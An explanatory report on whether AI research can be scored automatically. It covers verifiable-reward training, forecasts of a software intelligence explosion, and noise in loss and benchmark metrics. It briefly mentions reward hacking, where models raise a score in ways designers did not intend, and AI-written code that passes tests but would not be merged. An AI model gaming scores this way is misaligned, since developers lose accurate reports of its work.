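# Is AI research and development a verifiable domain?

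## What makes a domain verifiable, and what does AI research consist of?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems. It includes devising training methods, writing the code for them, running experiments on clusters of chips and deciding which results go into the next model. AI systems already do part of this work, and how much more of it they can learn depends partly on whether a program can score it. Since 2024, language models have improved especially fast at mathematics and coding, where developers can train a model on huge numbers of its own scored attempts. A verifiable domain is a field in which a program can score most attempts cheaply, quickly and reliably. AI research seems to fit this definition in that it produces many numerical results, but it also involves choices whose merit may not be clear for months, if ever.

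### Training on checked answers

The training method in question is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs a language model that can already make some headway on the tasks, a stock of problems, and a verifier, meaning a procedure, usually a program, that scores an attempt without human judgment. Training then goes round a loop:

1. The model writes several attempts at one problem, say a competition question with a known answer. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
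2. The verifier scores each attempt, for instance 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not.
3. An update rule adjusts the model's internal weights, so that high-scoring attempts become more probable and low-scoring ones less.
4. The loop starts again with another problem, many thousands of times over.

The third step can use very simple arithmetic. One common rule, group relative policy optimization, takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The credit applies to the whole attempt because the verifier's score doesn't show which line of reasoning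 made it succeed.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models. Until then the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer and then does the scoring. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of that method and put a verification function in the reward model's place:

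$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\left[\,v(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right)\right]$$

$x$ is the problem, $y$ the attempt and $v$ the verifier's score. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it was before this training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using the approach to train its first reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The developers didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them prone to reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the designer did not intend. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey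 since updated, reports that the final training stage did use learned preference scores for helpfulness and safety, qualities that nobody had a rule for.

A verifier can give a graded score instead of a pass or fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines a verifier's output as any whole number from 0 to some maximum, and counts both unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as intended) and measures of overlap between image regions as verifiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where the method applies as mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. It also names one remaining way to fail, which may be the most important one for research: an answer can pass the check without being correct.

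### Degrees of verifiability

Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized from such gaps, claiming that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He listed five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is (objectivity), a check takes seconds (speed), many checks can run at once (scale), the score closely follows the quality of the solution (low noise), and the score can rank solutions rather than only mark them right or wrong (graded scores).

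Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test for health benefits. Work done in advance can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of test cases does the same for a coding problem. Developers package the task, its tools and files, and its scoring procedure together as an environment. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy sets much the same requirements for an environment as Wei does, and adds that it must be resettable so that a new attempt can start from scratch.

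Wei's "low noise" combines two properties that are better kept separate. One is scatter, or how much the score varies when the same attempt is graded again, and the other is fidelity, or how closely the score tracks the real goal. Repeating the measurement averages out scatter but doesn't improve fidelity. A unit test with poor coverage, for example, gives the same result on every run and misses the same errors each time. Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, traces this problem to the fact that a person chooses what the machine checks, and two people would rarely write the same tests for the same system. Fidelity therefore belongs on the list as a sixth property.

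Generalization matters more in AI research than in Wei's favourite example, Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that encloses eleven unit hexagons. For that problem, it doesn't matter if the method works on nothing else. A new way of training models, however, is valuable only if it also works on models that nobody has trained yet.

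Wei's law is a generalisation from experience, and the proportionality it describes has not been measured. Part of the evidence for it is also circular. Wei notes that benchmarks lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record of solved benchmarks contained few hard-to-check ones to begin with.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, offers better evidence. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested each curve on later data. Three of the measures had sped up: Epoch AI's own composite index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the time horizon published by the evaluator METR (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time). Two straight lines fitted these three measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through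 a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose roughly two to three times as fast. All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although it is also scored automatically. Models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets and are scored on the accuracy of the resulting predictions, which is closer to AI research than what the other measures test. Epoch AI suggests that the format (five submissions, no outside tools) has not been a focus of recent training. It adds that a change of pace would be hard to detect with only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If the first explanation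 is right, a checkable score is not enough to speed up progress; developers also have to train on that kind of task. Either way, the analysis does not directly test Wei's law, because it includes no trend for work that is hard to check.

### A proof and a training run compared

Mathematics written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, is about as verifiable as intellectual work gets. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the proofs establish that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n×n matrix (a close relative of the determinant) with a number of operations that grows only polynomially in n. Both proofs came with Lean versions, which Aaronson, a complexity theorist,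 considers a higher standard of certainty than journals require.

In an ordinary machine-learning experiment, a team might test whether a new optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, beats the old one. The team trains a model with each and compares the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text.

Mathematics and AI research are closer in objectivity than one might expect. Mathematicians agree that a valid proof settles the matter, and machine learning researchers agree that lower loss is better. Machine learning researchers argue instead about whether a comparison was fair, for instance whether the team tuned the old optimiser as carefully as the new one.

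They differ more in speed and scale. Anthropic's formal proof has 324 files and roughly 73,000 lines, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Very long proofs can take a lot of computing power to check, but even these can fit on one machine. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, describes a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that exhausted the memory of the writer's computer and compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores. A training experiment can be small enough for a single chip, but the runs that determine what goes into a leading model take thousands of chips for weeks, and a developer cannot do many of them at once.

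Training results are also noisy, whereas Lean gives the same file the same verdict every time. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers end with different losses (researchers call this seed variance), so a small gain may be luck.

The experiment does better than Lean on only one property, graded scores. A slightly better optimiser gets a slightly lower loss, whereas Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. Lean accepted the proofs of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's theorems, although Anthropic's theorem is stronger. It shows that a circuit needs at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ operations, compared with $\exp(\Omega(\log^{5/4} n))$ in OpenAI's, but that ranking comes from reading the two statements.

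They differ in kind on fidelity. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement is the one its writer intended. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. Of 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed it did. Lean has also had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that could let a false proof through. These gaps are narrow, though, and people know how to close them. A tool called Comparator (documentation mirrored at ecosyste.ms) confirms that a solution proves exactly the statement in a separate challenge file, using only permitted axioms. People still have to read the statement, which can mean reading thousands of lines of definitions, but only once.

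Reading an optimiser experiment does not settle what its result means. Researchers use a small model's loss to predict a large model's loss, and the large model's loss to predict how useful it will be. Either prediction can be wrong, and finding out requires more and bigger experiments. Unlike a proof, the result can also become outdated, because an optimiser that works best on this year's models may not work best on next year's.

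### The stages of AI research

A single experiment is a small part of an AI researcher's job, and a list of the other tasks helps show how much of the job a program could score. O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, is little use here because it describes the closest job in only fifteen tasks, the first of which amounts to solving problems with computers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of over sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Epoch AI made the list to guard against streetlighting, the habit of extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement). These ratings are the institute's own judgments of how far AI does each task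 now, not of whether a program can check it.

Writing code is the part of AI research that comes closest to meeting the conditions of RLVR, because tests run in seconds and crashes are obvious. But some bugs in research code are harder to detect, because a program that loads its data incorrectly will often finish running and print a plausible number.

Running experiments also gives quick feedback. Epoch AI divides its Run category into monitoring training and evaluation runs, maintaining the hardware, and keeping the public service reliable. Monitoring tools show a failed machine or a sudden jump in loss almost immediately. Slower problems are harder to judge. If an engineer stops a run because its curve looks poor on the third day, nobody learns whether the run would have recovered.

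Researchers can usually check hypotheses, experimental designs and interpretations one training run later. The results can test a hypothesis if somebody wrote it down in a form that a measurement could disprove. If a team concludes that its gain came from the optimiser and not from a change in learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), another run with the learning rate held fixed can prove the team wrong. Before the run, a person or a model can grade the plan against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the experiment has a proper control, but that grading relies on the judgment that a verifier was supposed to replace.

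Choosing a problem and deciding what to scale up are the hardest parts of AI research to verify. The results come late, there are few such decisions to learn from, and a company seldom pays for the large run it decided against, so there is usually no comparison to show whether the choice was right. Researchers use the term "research taste" for skill at choosing problems, designing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions. Epoch AI divided these tasks especially finely because people disagree about them. Its example is deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe.

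AI may be able to learn stages of research that have no checker of their own, because RLVR rewards a whole attempt for its final answer without scoring the steps in between. If an AI agent went through a full cycle, from hypothesis to measured result, training could in principle use that result to reward every choice along the way, including those that depend on research taste. Whether this works depends on how long and expensive the cycle is, and on whether the final measurement is reliable. The list of stages may also become outdated, since Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems could make progress in ways unlike today's human research.

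The table divides the cycle into seven stages and matches each to the nearest of Epoch AI's categories. It leaves out Communicate because AI agents may not need to write memos to one another.

| Stage | Nearest category | Possible check | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Decide | Search for earlier work that already solves it; later, whether the result proved useful | Minutes for the search; months or years for the rest |
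| Forming a hypothesis | Design | Whether its stated prediction came true | After the experiment |
| Designing experiments | Design | Budget and controls beforehand; whether the result told rival explanations apart | Minutes for the plan; after the run for its value |
| Writing code | Build | Tests, crashes, reproduction of a known result | Seconds to hours; silent bugs may surface much later |
| Running and monitoring | Run | Hardware faults, chip use, jumps in loss | Seconds to hours; never, for a run stopped early |
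| Interpreting results | Analyze | Repeats with new random seeds; follow-up runs that isolate the cause | One or more further runs |
| Deciding what to scale up | Decide | Performance of the large run against a forecast from small ones | Weeks to months, usually without the rejected option for comparison |

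## Why do forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on the answer?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could therefore design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) links this idea to current talk of recursive self-improvement, which centres on AI systems that write code without human supervision.

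Current forecasts often start from a less capable machine than Good's. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more chips. That could begin with systems that are excellent at AI research but weak at most other work, so it matters whether AI research is more like proving theorems or running a company.

### The objection and the reply

Much valuable work, such as devising a business plan or a diplomatic strategy, cannot be scored automatically within seconds. According to the open-ended-work objection, the gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding will not extend to such work, and transformative AI is further off than one would expect from benchmarks.

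The reply accepts that most work is hard to check but holds that one checkable field is enough:

1. AI research is a verifiable domain.
2. Reinforcement learning can therefore make AI superhuman at AI research.
3. AI research then becomes much faster.
4. The systems that come out of it can learn open-ended work too.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reasons this way. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, progress in verifiable domains had convinced him that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He does not deny that today's models are weak at ordinary jobs, and had spent a year and a half arguing that they lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result (Patel, 2026,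 *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

The argument needs all four steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 41% chance, unless there is another way to reach it.

### Is a score for research enough to train a superhuman researcher?

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which coding agents mature into research agents and AI progress speeds up enormously. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Tulu 3 models, responded to it in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He doubts that the parts of AI research that have held progress back are verifiable. He grants that a program can score other parts, such as lowering the loss or getting more text through a model, but says researchers also look through data, build intuitions and launch large runs on a hunch. He argues that optimising a loss or a benchmark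 score would not have led anyone to train GPT-3.

One of Lambert's examples is weaker than it looks, because an agent that tried enough data mixtures might have found the same result. The Tulu 3 team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that no one could have reached by hill-climbing, but the team could see the improvement in its scores. GPT-3 is a better example because no one could see how well the idea worked without a very expensive run.

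Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Interconnects that developers can measure whether a model's research insight improved performance and use that measurement as a reward, at least at small scale. He said they can also train models to forecast the results of training runs. He expects some of this skill to carry over to larger problems, though he calls it a big unknown whether reinforcement learning can teach AI to be a good scientist.

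Even a good score may not produce superhuman ability. Lambert observes that the systems that went furthest beyond people, such as the Go program AlphaGo, trained in environments that contained the whole task. A Go program can play millions of complete games, but no company can fully train millions of frontier models. Lambert also cited the lack of discoveries by language models, but AI has since proved VP ≠ VNP. Such proofs are strong evidence that AI can surpass people in fields where results can be checked well, but they don't show that AI research is one of those fields.

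### How much faster could research become?

Lambert also gives three reasons to expect slower progress: each further gain requires more computing, AI products have so many components that improving one changes the whole less, and companies short of chips are unlikely to give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of them. Greenblatt finds the last point odd. He says the cost of running a model of given quality was already falling 9- to 40-fold a year, so automated researchers who made it fall much faster would pay for themselves. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress from coding assistants, but still no fast takeoff.

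*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) reduces this disagreement to the value of one number. Its model starts when AI can do every task in AI R&D and holds the stock of chips fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Suppose one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. In this second case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months, though physical limits would stop progress before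 then.

The returns parameter $r$ is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each software doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below. For example, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last with $r=0.7$ and 37% less time with $r=3$. Progress can still be fast while it is slowing. If the first doubling took a month, $r=0.7$ would give roughly a 30-fold improvement within the first year.

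Eth and Davidson drew mainly on Epoch AI's estimates of $r$ for several kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (logic puzzles) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

They then raised their guess to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out most gains from prompting, fine-tuning and new capabilities. But the historical gains came while researchers had more chips every year, so they lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario with fixed hardware. That range includes both a fizzle and an explosion. In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less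 than one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%.

The model depends on verifiability in two ways, although verifiability isn't part of the definition of $r$. First, the model starts from full automation, so if AI cannot learn to choose research directions, the loop never begins in the form that Eth and Davidson describe. Second, the estimates come from the part of progress that can be checked. Researchers can measure how much less computation a program needs to reach a fixed score, but have no comparable measure of new capabilities, which Eth and Davidson think matter more.

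### Coding and research taste in the AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts full automation in stages rather than assuming it. An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher in research taste, which makes human researchers obsolete. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

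The model treats coding and taste separately because they do different things for a research team. Automated coding lets the team carry out more experiments, until it runs short of chips. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. In simplified form:

$$R = T \times X, \qquad \frac{\dot S}{S} = S^{-\beta}R$$

$R$ is research effort, $T$ is taste, $X$ is the rate of experiments and $S$ is the efficiency of AI software. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the supply of chips keeps $X$ constant while taste improves in proportion to $S^m$, the growth rate of software is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$, so progress accelerates whenever $m$ exceeds $\beta$. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity", and the fastest takeoffs in its simulations usually involve one. The ratio $m/\beta$ plays the same role here as $r$ in Eth and Davidson's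 model.

So the fastest forecasts rely on research taste, which includes some of the hardest parts of AI research to verify. The equations have no term for whether a program can score taste. That assumption is part of the forecasters' guess at how quickly taste improves, and they acknowledge that only some of the model's settings are based on data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Eli Lifland revised the guess, raising two settings for taste, after early results from the test that became *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026).

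The blog post *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) estimates how much this assumption matters by splitting research taste in the model into two skills. "Transfer" is skill at finding small-scale gains that hold up in a large run, which later runs can check. "Validity" is skill at finding gains in a metric that also bring real value, which is much harder to check. If both improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If validity improves by only 0.5, it arrives in February 2029. On these numbers, weak feedback on one of the two skills delays TED-AI by 20 months. The 0.5 is an assumption, though, and nobody has measured how fast validity improves.

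### From AI research to everything else

An AI that is superhuman at AI research may still be unable to run a hospital. Whether such a system would succeed at many other tasks was one of the main disagreements at a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants found it self-evident that it would, while others thought that companies would first have to gather a great deal of data from each new field.

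Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to two properties: sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and how far a field depends on serial experiments, where each trial has to finish before anyone can design the next. If automated researchers produced systems that learned from a few examples, the shortage of data would matter much less. A program can also measure sample efficiency on many tasks, which makes it a natural target for automated research. But a five-year clinical trial would still take five years, however well systems learned, unless a simulation could replace it.

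Companies have started on the slower route. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) describes an industry that hires experts to turn office work into training environments. For a cross-border company buyout, for example, an expert designs a simulated data room, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments, and agents now help build them. This approach could bring AI to many fields without a sudden leap from research ability to general ability, but each environment is only as good as its criteria. Tom Reed, quoted by ronbodkin, argues that in most fields outside coding, the necessary data will come only from using AI throughout the economy.

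### Three ways round the need for a verifier

AI might automate research even if a program can score only a small part of it. First, skills might transfer from checkable work to uncheckable work. A model that learns to find its own mistakes in mathematics may also find them in an experimental plan. Greenblatt points out that many current abilities come from fairly distant generalisation. Lambert agrees that generalisation happens but thinks it is too erratic to count on, and says that AI researchers mostly solve the domains they focus on. If Greenblatt is right, the rest of the argument could hold even if its first step is false.

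Learned judges could also supply the reward, by grading research proposals or conclusions. CSET's participants reported that companies already use models as judges on a massive scale, for instance to filter training data and grade solutions. Judging research ideas is harder. In TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, models see pairs of proposals for AI safety research and pick the one that experienced researchers prefer. The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score anywhere between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is weak evidence of any skill. A model would learn little from a reward this noisy, and training hard to maximize it would encourage reward hacking.

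The remaining option is for people to keep the judgment while AI does everything else. A standard formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows how far that can go. If AI does a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If coding, running experiments and routine analysis take up 80% of the time in a research project, and AI does them ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the remaining 20% would take as long as before, which limits the speed-up to 5 times. The limit rises to 20 times with 95% automated, and to 100 times with 99%.

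A fivefold speed-up would still be enormous, since it would fit ten years of research into two. But it would not be an explosion, because the speed of the work people do would limit overall progress. The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but the mix may change. When code takes almost no effort to write, a team with enough chips can test ten ideas instead of debating which one to test, so experiments replace some of the judgment. CSET's workshop also considered the opposite case, in which progress keeps creating new tasks that only people can do, so the share $f$ levels off or falls.

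METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) relies less on the distinction between coding and research taste. It uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median run passes 99% automation of AI R&D in late 2032, and most runs reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035. These results don't require superhuman research taste. But the model extrapolates existing trends in computing and automation, so it assumes that automation will not stall at the tasks nobody can check.

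### Why new evidence may not settle the disagreement

CSET's participants agreed that leading companies already use their best models to build better ones, and most expected the practice to grow. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for now. They disagreed about whether progress would lead rapidly to very advanced systems or level off with AI still below human ability in important areas.

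Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement between people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress, because each group can explain away results that favour the other. When AI takes over more research tasks, the first group sees the start of a feedback loop. The second group can apply the open-ended-work objection to AI research and answer that those tasks were unusually easy to define and assess, and that the next ones won't be.

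A test of that warning came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Before that, in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, such a large effect had less than a 4% chance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) quickly revised their forecasts, and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* they now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

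Others concluded much less from the same estimate. Salvaggio stresses that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, had redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that the estimate is relevant to the automation of AI research but says it is irrelevant to the step from there to expertise in everything else, the step that people with longer timelines usually dispute. He also thinks extra computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration.

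## Which results of machine-learning research can be checked automatically?

The argument for a software intelligence explosion starts from the claim that a program can score AI research. Many results in the field are numbers, such as a model's loss, benchmark accuracy, speed, memory use and cost. Researchers also use numbers to judge which of two methods did better and whether a published result holds up when repeated. Some of these scores are much noisier than others, and each leaves out something researchers care about.

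### Pretraining loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. A program gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate". It does this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text held back from training, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30 nats.

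A language model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, is close to ideal for automatic checking. The text itself supplies the correct answers, and every token contributes to the score, so even small improvements are detectable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes loss as a shared measure for AI companies and publishes OpenAI's own record of it.

Pretraining loss does not reflect changes made to a model after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

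Loss is also a poor way to compare training datasets, because a model tends to do better on test text that resembles what it trained on. Patel and Han (2026) faced this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they trained small models on datasets from different years. They compared the models on ten benchmarks instead, which was noisier, and ran several seeds to reduce the noise.

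### Converting loss into compute

A fall of 0.02 nats means little by itself. Researchers make it meaningful with a scaling law, a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of computing:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$L$ is the loss and $C$ is the training compute, usually counted in arithmetic operations. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. $A$ sets the size of the reducible part, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the curve to the lowest loss found at each level of compute, so the law describes only well-tuned training.

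*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) derives the formula from a more detailed one. Suppose the reducible loss has two parts, one shrinking as $N^{-a}$ and the other as $D^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so on a fixed budget, a bigger model must train on less text. As the budget grows, the best split between the two makes both parts of the loss shrink at the same rate, which gives $\alpha = ab/(a+b)$.

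Now suppose a new method cuts the reducible loss by a fraction $g$ at the same compute. The old method could match it with $m$ times as much compute, where

$$A\,(mC)^{-\alpha} = (1-g)\,A\,C^{-\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = (1-g)^{-1/\alpha}$$

This $m$ is the compute multiplier. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a 1% fall in the reducible loss is equivalent to about 22% more compute ($0.99^{-20} \approx 1.22$). With $\alpha = 0.15$, the same fall is equivalent to only 7% more. The multiplier also depends on the estimate of $E$. If half the loss is irreducible, a 1% fall in the whole loss is a 2% fall in the reducible part, which is equivalent to 50% more compute at $\alpha = 0.05$. Nobody can observe $E$ directly, so two teams with the same measurements can report different multipliers.

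*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), for example, tests a new way of passing information between a network's layers. At the largest of four model sizes, the new design lowered training loss by 2.7% compared with a standard one, and the multiplier averaged 1.58 over the four sizes.

A multiplier can also change with scale, so it is incomplete without the scale at which it was measured. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made networks deeper partway through training, which changed the scaling exponent as well as the constant. The multiplier was 1.55 at $10^{20}$ operations and 1.8 at $1.2\times10^{21}$, and they project 2.7 at $10^{25}$. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for this dependence on scale by defining the gain from a new method as a function of compute.

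### Benchmark accuracy

Accuracy is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model gets right. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the noise in measured accuracy into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently on another try, and averaging over many tries reduces it. Data noise arises because the benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it might have contained. More tries don't reduce data noise, but comparing two models question by question removes much of it, since similar models tend to do poorly on the same questions.

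Wang calculates the noise in scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/164}$, or about 4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, and significance at the 5% level requires 1.96 standard errors, so two models have to differ by about 11 points. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. More computing and a better analysis can therefore remove most of the noise.

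Agents add more noise because they take many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that come with tests. The gap between a set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next token, didn't remove the variation. Attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. A gain of two or three points reported from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

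Short tests have a similar problem because their scores vary from run to run. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), rescoring the same model on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, gave a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points, even though each score averaged 32 attempts per problem. Retraining the model adds more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different random seeds and found roughly twice as much variation as the usual error bar suggests.

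*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, proposes a way to tell which benchmarks are worth using during development. It defines signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by their mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few saved versions of its training run, also divided by the mean. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio were better at predicting from small models which dataset would work best for larger ones.

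Changing the scoring rule can greatly raise the ratio. Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marks with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The new score shows progress even before a small model can solve any of the problems. But it measures problem-solving less directly, because a model can give a correct answer a fairly high probability and still write a wrong one.

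Even a precise accuracy score measures only the aspects of quality that the answer key covers. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the recent AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

### Speed, memory and cost

A program can time how long training takes to reach a target loss, or how long a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a chip) takes to finish. Kernel timings vary with the chip's temperature and with other jobs on the machine, but a kernel often runs in a fraction of a second, so repeating the measurement thousands of times takes little time. Timed training runs are noisier, because a run can reach the target early by chance, depending on its random seed.

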